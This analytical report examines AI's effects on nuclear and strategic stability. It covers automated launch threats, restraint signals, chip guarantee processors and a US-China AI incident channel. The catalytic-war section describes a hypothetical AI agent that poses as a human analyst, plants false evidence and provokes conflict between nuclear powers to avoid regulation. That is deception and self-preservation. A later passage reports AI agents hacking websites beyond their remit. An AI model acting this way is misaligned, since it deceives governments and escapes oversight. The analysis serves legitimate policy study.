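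Nuclear threats are often hard to believe, because a leader who carried one out against a nuclear power would risk the destruction of their own country. Automation could make the threat more credible by taking the decision away from the leader. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

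A small change in an ally's estimate of the risk of nuclear attack can determine whether it joins a war. Suppose Russia threatens a nuclear attack on an ally of Estonia if it helps defend the country. The ally values defending Estonia at 10 and would lose 1,000 in the attack, so it should help if it thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that Russia will carry out its threat. If it puts that chance at 0.5 per cent when a person decides whether to launch and 5 per cent when a machine does, automating the decision is enough to keep the ally out of the war.

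The survey is weaker evidence about what a government would do in a real crisis. Respondents could assume the weapons were automated, but a real opponent would wonder whether the Russian leader had kept a way to turn the automation off. Inspecting a missile would not answer that question, and the leader would have a strong incentive to lie. A government might therefore claim to have automated its weapons without doing so, which would be safer for everyone than actually automating them, as long as others believed the claim.

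If the automation were real, it could start a nuclear war by mistake. If a system has a 1 per cent chance each year of firing on a false alarm, the risk over ten years is about 10 per cent, or about 18 per cent if two rivals each have such a system. A machine built only to retaliate can wait for signs of nuclear explosions, but one that enforces a threat over Estonia has to recognise something much less distinct, such as NATO troops entering a war zone, and it might mistake an aid convoy or an exercise for them.

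Automating launch decisions has mixed effects on the pressure to strike first. A system that can launch without orders from leaders reduces what an attacker can gain by killing them. But a government that learns its rival will switch on such a system next month has a reason to attack before then. Once the system is running, a phone call between leaders may no longer prevent a launch, which is one reason for pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

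### A crisis started by a third party

Strategists call a nuclear war or a worsening crisis between two states "catalytic" when a third party deliberately causes it. They usually assume the third party is a small nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, adds an AI agent that pays for its own computing power and keeps running without people. The agent would not need access to any nuclear system.

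In one of Panda's examples, an AI agent poses online as a human analyst who studies a country's missiles. Its work is accurate for a long time, and a rival country's intelligence agency comes to rely on it. During a crisis, the agent publishes convincing but false evidence that the first country has moved warheads to a forward base. The rival concludes that it has less warning time than it thought and puts its forces on higher alert. In another example, two nuclear powers are trying to regulate the computers the agent runs on, so it provokes a quarrel between them to protect itself. Panda also imagines agents forging messages between governments or paying militias to start fighting along a disputed border.

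Panda presents these problems as hypothetical but plausible. People could cause most of them without a self-sustaining agent, and a spy agency could run the false analyst today. But such an agent would be harder to deter because it has no territory to threaten. A frightened government might also mistake it for a rival's agent and retaliate against that rival.

False evidence can also do harm even after people learn to expect it. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, has warned that AI-made deception is undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). A leader who distrusts every image is less likely to attack because of a forgery, but may also ignore genuine evidence that a rival is standing down.

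### How AI could give leaders more time

The case for using AI in a crisis rests partly on how often people and older systems fail. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and took it for a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews, and President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase before the alarm passed. Software that compared radar tracks with announced launches could have found the notice in seconds.

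A strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, involved a similar failure. Investigators found that the US military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. AI could help close such gaps, but the military was already using it to select targets on a large scale in that war, and a longer target list gives people more to check.

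Time for a second check can make a large difference. The warning sign in the earlier example caught 80 per cent of real dangers but gave 180 false alarms for every 80 correct ones. If the sign warned of a nuclear attack and a government struck after every alarm, 180 of every 260 strikes would be responses to false alarms.

Suppose AI saves enough time for a second, independent check that is just as accurate, and the government strikes only if both checks indicate an attack. Mistaken strikes fall from 180 to 36, but the second check also wrongly dismisses 16 of the 80 real attacks. A country whose submarines can retaliate afterwards can accept that risk more easily.

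A second check helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the first. If the same model reads both sets of data, it may make the same mistake twice, which would leave the government more confident but no better informed. A person who looks at the original cargo list or radar track is a more independent check than a second model.

Governments would also have to give the time AI saves to the people who check and decide. The Pentagon wants AI partly to make decisions faster than China and other rivals. If each side expects the other to act sooner, commanders on both sides will be under pressure to use the saved time to strike.

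## What could reduce the incentive to attack

Extra time to check an alarm may prevent a mistaken strike, but it does little to restrain a government that, after careful thought, wants to attack because it fears what its rival will do once stronger or cannot tell what the rival is building. Each of these causes of war needs a different remedy.

### A promise that survives dominance

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses the commitment problem of how the United States could convince rivals such as China that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest think giving up the option of destroying rival states could be in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war would probably do it great harm even if it won.

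Such a promise is hard to believe because American leaders would have to keep it when they were far more powerful than they are now. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The leaders' aims could also change, either because voters replace them or because the same people want more once they can have it. Japan withdrew from the Washington naval treaty after a similar change in its leaders' aims.

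The United States would not have to remove all doubt, however. China would have reason to attack only if it thought that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States might gain one and use it to end China's independence. In the earlier weapons programme example, the adversary attacked when it saw more than a 25 per cent chance of the outcome it feared. Suppose Chinese leaders apply the same threshold. They see a 70 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 60 per cent chance that it would use it against them. The combined chance is about 29 per cent, so they attack. If evidence of American restraint lowers the 60 per cent to 50, the combined chance falls just below 25 per cent and they wait. The reassurance may also need to last only until China catches up.

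Patell and Guest adapt one of Fearon's models to test which signals could provide such evidence. Suppose dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and either government would lose 30 in a preventive war. If the penalty for breaking a public promise not to dominate China is 20, the aggressive government would break it and still gain 80. Only a penalty of at least 100 would stop it. Voters might not punish a broken promise to a foreign rival, and other countries would have little power to punish a state that dominated them.

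Spending money in advance is even less convincing as a sign of restraint. In this example, a restrained government would pay up to 30 for a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate. A gesture that cost more than 30 would therefore signal aggression.

Patell and Guest also assess specific measures:

| Measure | Who bears the cost | How a rival would notice cheating | Why a rival might not believe it |
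|---|---|---|---|
| Private assurances | Almost nobody | Probably only when it was too late | Any government can give them |
| Rules in AI systems that require respect for other countries' sovereignty | Developers and the armed forces | By testing the systems, if the United States allowed it | Users can often get round such rules, and anyone with a copy of the model can remove them cheaply |
| More power for Congress over first strikes | The president, who loses freedom of action | From public debates, though covert action could stay secret | An AI-enabled strike might be over before Congress could object |
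| American chips held in another country | The United States, which could lose them | The host country would see an attack and could seize or destroy the chips | The United States might take them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | The armed forces, which lose offensive options | Through inspections of the weapons and searches for unrestricted ones | Either side might fool the sensors |
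| Automatic shutdown of important American assets after a first strike | The United States, which also risks a false alarm | Sensors would have to detect the strike | The United States might build new systems outside the arrangement |

No single near-term measure is likely to reassure a rival, but several together might reassure one that was already uncertain. Some measures could backfire. For example, if Congress demanded closer oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, foreign governments might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

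Holding chips abroad looks the most practical of the drastic measures, because the United States could still use them remotely. To avoid losing them, it would have to overpower its rival and the host country at the same time. But Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such terms today. A host that controlled much of US computing power could also use the chips for blackmail.

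Limits on the AI systems themselves leave another gap, because a system that refuses to design weapons may still make discoveries that engineers turn into weapons, or help to build a successor that does not refuse. Closing that gap could mean blocking much useful research. If developers made the limits permanent, they might also be unable to correct a dangerous fault.

### Proof from inside the chip

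A rival has more reason to believe a promise it can check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a "guarantee processor" to each powerful AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if someone tampers with it. A government could then prove claims about its past or future use of the chips, for example that a data centre had followed agreed safety rules. Patell and Guest note that the devices might also preserve a balance of power when one country's AI would otherwise pull far ahead.

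A rival would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. To prevent similar suspicions, governments could design the device together and make one another justify each choice. If they didn't trust each other enough to do that, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed. Buyers would probably bear most of the expense. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the second processor might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost.

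Cheating could begin at the factory, so representatives of each bloc would watch production, and inspectors would test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 5,000 compromised devices the chance would be above 99 per cent, but with a single one it would be 0.1 per cent. Sampling works best against a state that wants to train a large system in secret, because that takes many chips. It offers little protection against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough.

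The devices would give no information about chips that lacked them. A state could stockpile ordinary chips or make new ones in secret, so Aarne and Petrie want an international register of chip factories, chips and data centres. They also expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for violations. A rival could not tell, even from perfect records of how a state had used its chips, how useful the resulting discoveries would be in a war.

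A weaker state would have good reason to trust a design it had helped to make, but it would give up hope of catching up in secret if it joined. The technology may also arrive too late to help if the race is fast. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that development could take several years.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors would have to examine systems closely to tell them apart. But AI is used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that close inspection would expose unrelated secrets. Inspectors who studied an AI model's code and training data might learn how to defeat the weapons that use it, whereas inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about the country's tanks or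 aircraft.

Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physical measurements, whereas no instrument gives a comparably objective reading of what an AI system will do. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz describe, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

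Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to keep military uses of AI visibly different from civilian ones, and to give up on controlling AI itself. They point out that governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept space rockets above ground, which made the two easier to tell apart.

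Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and AI companies form a "cartel" to set rules for military AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on distinct hardware and isolated networks, and submit to regular audits. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same standards. Companies would bear much of the cost, but Vaynman and Volpe expect them to join because governments are major customers and exclusion can be expensive. American chemical companies, for example, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it might have cost them $600 million a year.

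A state could cheat by leaving out the watermark and running military software in a civilian data centre. Auditors who found a watermark would know that a system was military, but its absence would prove little. The cartel might still help with familiar weapons, such as missiles hidden on a cargo ship that AI can steer without a crew, because common standards might make armed ships easier to recognise.

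The proposal is much less useful in a race for a decisive advantage. Vaynman and Volpe accept that it can work only if any secret lead would be short and limited, and if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions, a state has little reason for preventive war even without a cartel. Countries outside the cartel might also see it as a way for the leaders to keep the best technology for themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which Vaynman and Volpe use as a model, barred India from sensitive technology until 2008.

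### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI programmes into three strategies. A state can protect its programme so that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten retaliation so that an attack seems too harmful to the attacker, or reassure its rival so that peace seems better than attacking.

A state that relies on protection has to spend on it in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Protection doesn't depend on a promise that the state could break, and a rival only has to believe that its attack would fail. But the defender has to cover every weak point, and an attack that takes few resources may be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. If the attacker would again lose 40 from the success of the defender's programme, it might consider a cyberattack that would set it back only 1 and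 have a one in ten chance of stopping the programme. The cyberattack is worthwhile whenever the attacker thinks the programme is more than 25 per cent likely to succeed. Mueller also counts strikes on a rival's offensive forces as a form of protection, although these could start the war that the state hoped to avoid.

Threats require less spending in advance, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But carrying out a threat would also hurt the country that made it, so a rival may doubt that it would follow through. A threat to destroy the attacker's AI programme in return might not deter a state that is losing the race, since that state might welcome the loss of both programmes.

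Retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked. Suppose that, on the same scale, the attacker's benefit from secret sabotage is 10 and the harm it would suffer from retaliation is 30. The threat deters only if the attacker thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the victim will identify it and retaliate.

The leading state could reassure rivals by sharing technology, being open about its progress, or leaving its data centres exposed to attack, though this would reduce its lead or its safety. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well, so that each would notice quickly if the other stopped. But reputations change slowly, and a suspicious rival can always find some action that seems to confirm its fears.

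The three strategies can undermine one another. A state cannot fully protect data centres that it leaves exposed to reassure its rival. Shared technology may help the rival plan an attack, and forces built for retaliation may look ready to strike first. Hiding a data centre underground can protect it but alarm a rival that notices the digging.

Placing a data centre near a city makes the threat of retaliation for an attack more believable, but Hendrycks and colleagues preferred remote sites to limit deaths.

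Better ways to identify an attacker support deterrence without threatening anyone, and Mueller considers them clearly desirable. Many forms of resilience also add little to a state's power to attack. He advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, though companies that need investors have strong reasons to exaggerate. China's leaders may not want to attack, and might instead let the United States reach AGI first, steal what they could, and expect China to make better use of AGI than the United States does.

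### Riding out an attack

Resilience is central to AGI Rideout, the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose for the United States. They want an American AI industry that can survive an attack, as nuclear forces with second-strike capability can. They also want new ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons appear. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

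Under AGI Rideout, the government would pay for new defences, but companies would bear much of the cost of spare sites and tighter security. They may resist unless officials convince them that the danger is real. The strategy does not depend on an agreement that China could break, and Chinese leaders would not have to trust American intentions to see that an attack would achieve little. They might still fear an American success, perhaps even more if they could no longer stop it, so the strategy reduces the opportunity for preventive war more than the motive.

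In another RAND proposal, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr tries to address the motive for attack as well. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Such a promise is easy to make, and an open attack would obviously break it, but secret sabotage might go undetected. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so resilience is the most important part of his plan too. He compares resilience to a secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and objects that MAIM relies instead on each side's readiness to attack first.

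Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance faster in some fields than in others. No government would then face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. If progress came in one leap instead, spare data centres might protect a country's computers but not its military position. He also wants the United States to keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. If China did the same, the race would continue, but both sides would have less reason to panic.

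### Pledges on nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of and involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

A government that never meant to automate nuclear launch gives up little by promising not to. A weaker nuclear power that wants automatic retaliation in case a first strike kills its leaders gives up more. Inspecting missiles would not reveal cheating, so rivals would have to rely on spies or on what they learned from exercises. They may still believe the promise, because few leaders want to hand such a decision to a machine.

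Human control of the decision does not prevent errors in the information behind it. Under the Lima wording, a president could make the final choice alone and still fire because an AI system had misread a radar track. The 2022 statement also covers the work that informs a decision but does not specify how much of that work a person must check.

### A line for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, quotes both governments' statements, which differ little except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

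The channel was still being set up in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let each country quickly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). He also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He was speaking about AI in general, not nuclear launch. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the channel again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

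Neither government's September statement defined an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end of the channel. The American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents broke into a Chinese power network, officials in Beijing would need a channel to help them judge whether Washington had ordered it.

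A simple denial would not help the Chinese government much in judging whether the intrusion was deliberate. Suppose it sees a 31 per cent chance that it was. An innocent government would certainly deny it, but a guilty one might deny it 90 per cent of the time, so a denial lowers the estimate only to 29 per cent. Now suppose the Americans instead offer details that Chinese engineers can check, such as which computers the agents used and how to shut them out. If an innocent government would do this 80 per cent of the time and a guilty one 20 per cent, the estimate falls from 31 to 10 per cent.

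The channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces risk through openness without limiting either side's weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think such measures may suit AI better than treaties for now, because governments are still working out how they want to use AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Running the channel would require little of either government, but using it could be embarrassing because reporting an incident reveals a weakness in a country's own systems. A government may therefore be tempted to stay silent. The other side would notice only if it discovered the incident itself, and it might then take the silence as a sign of guilt. U.S. officials might also have to get the details from a private company before passing them on.
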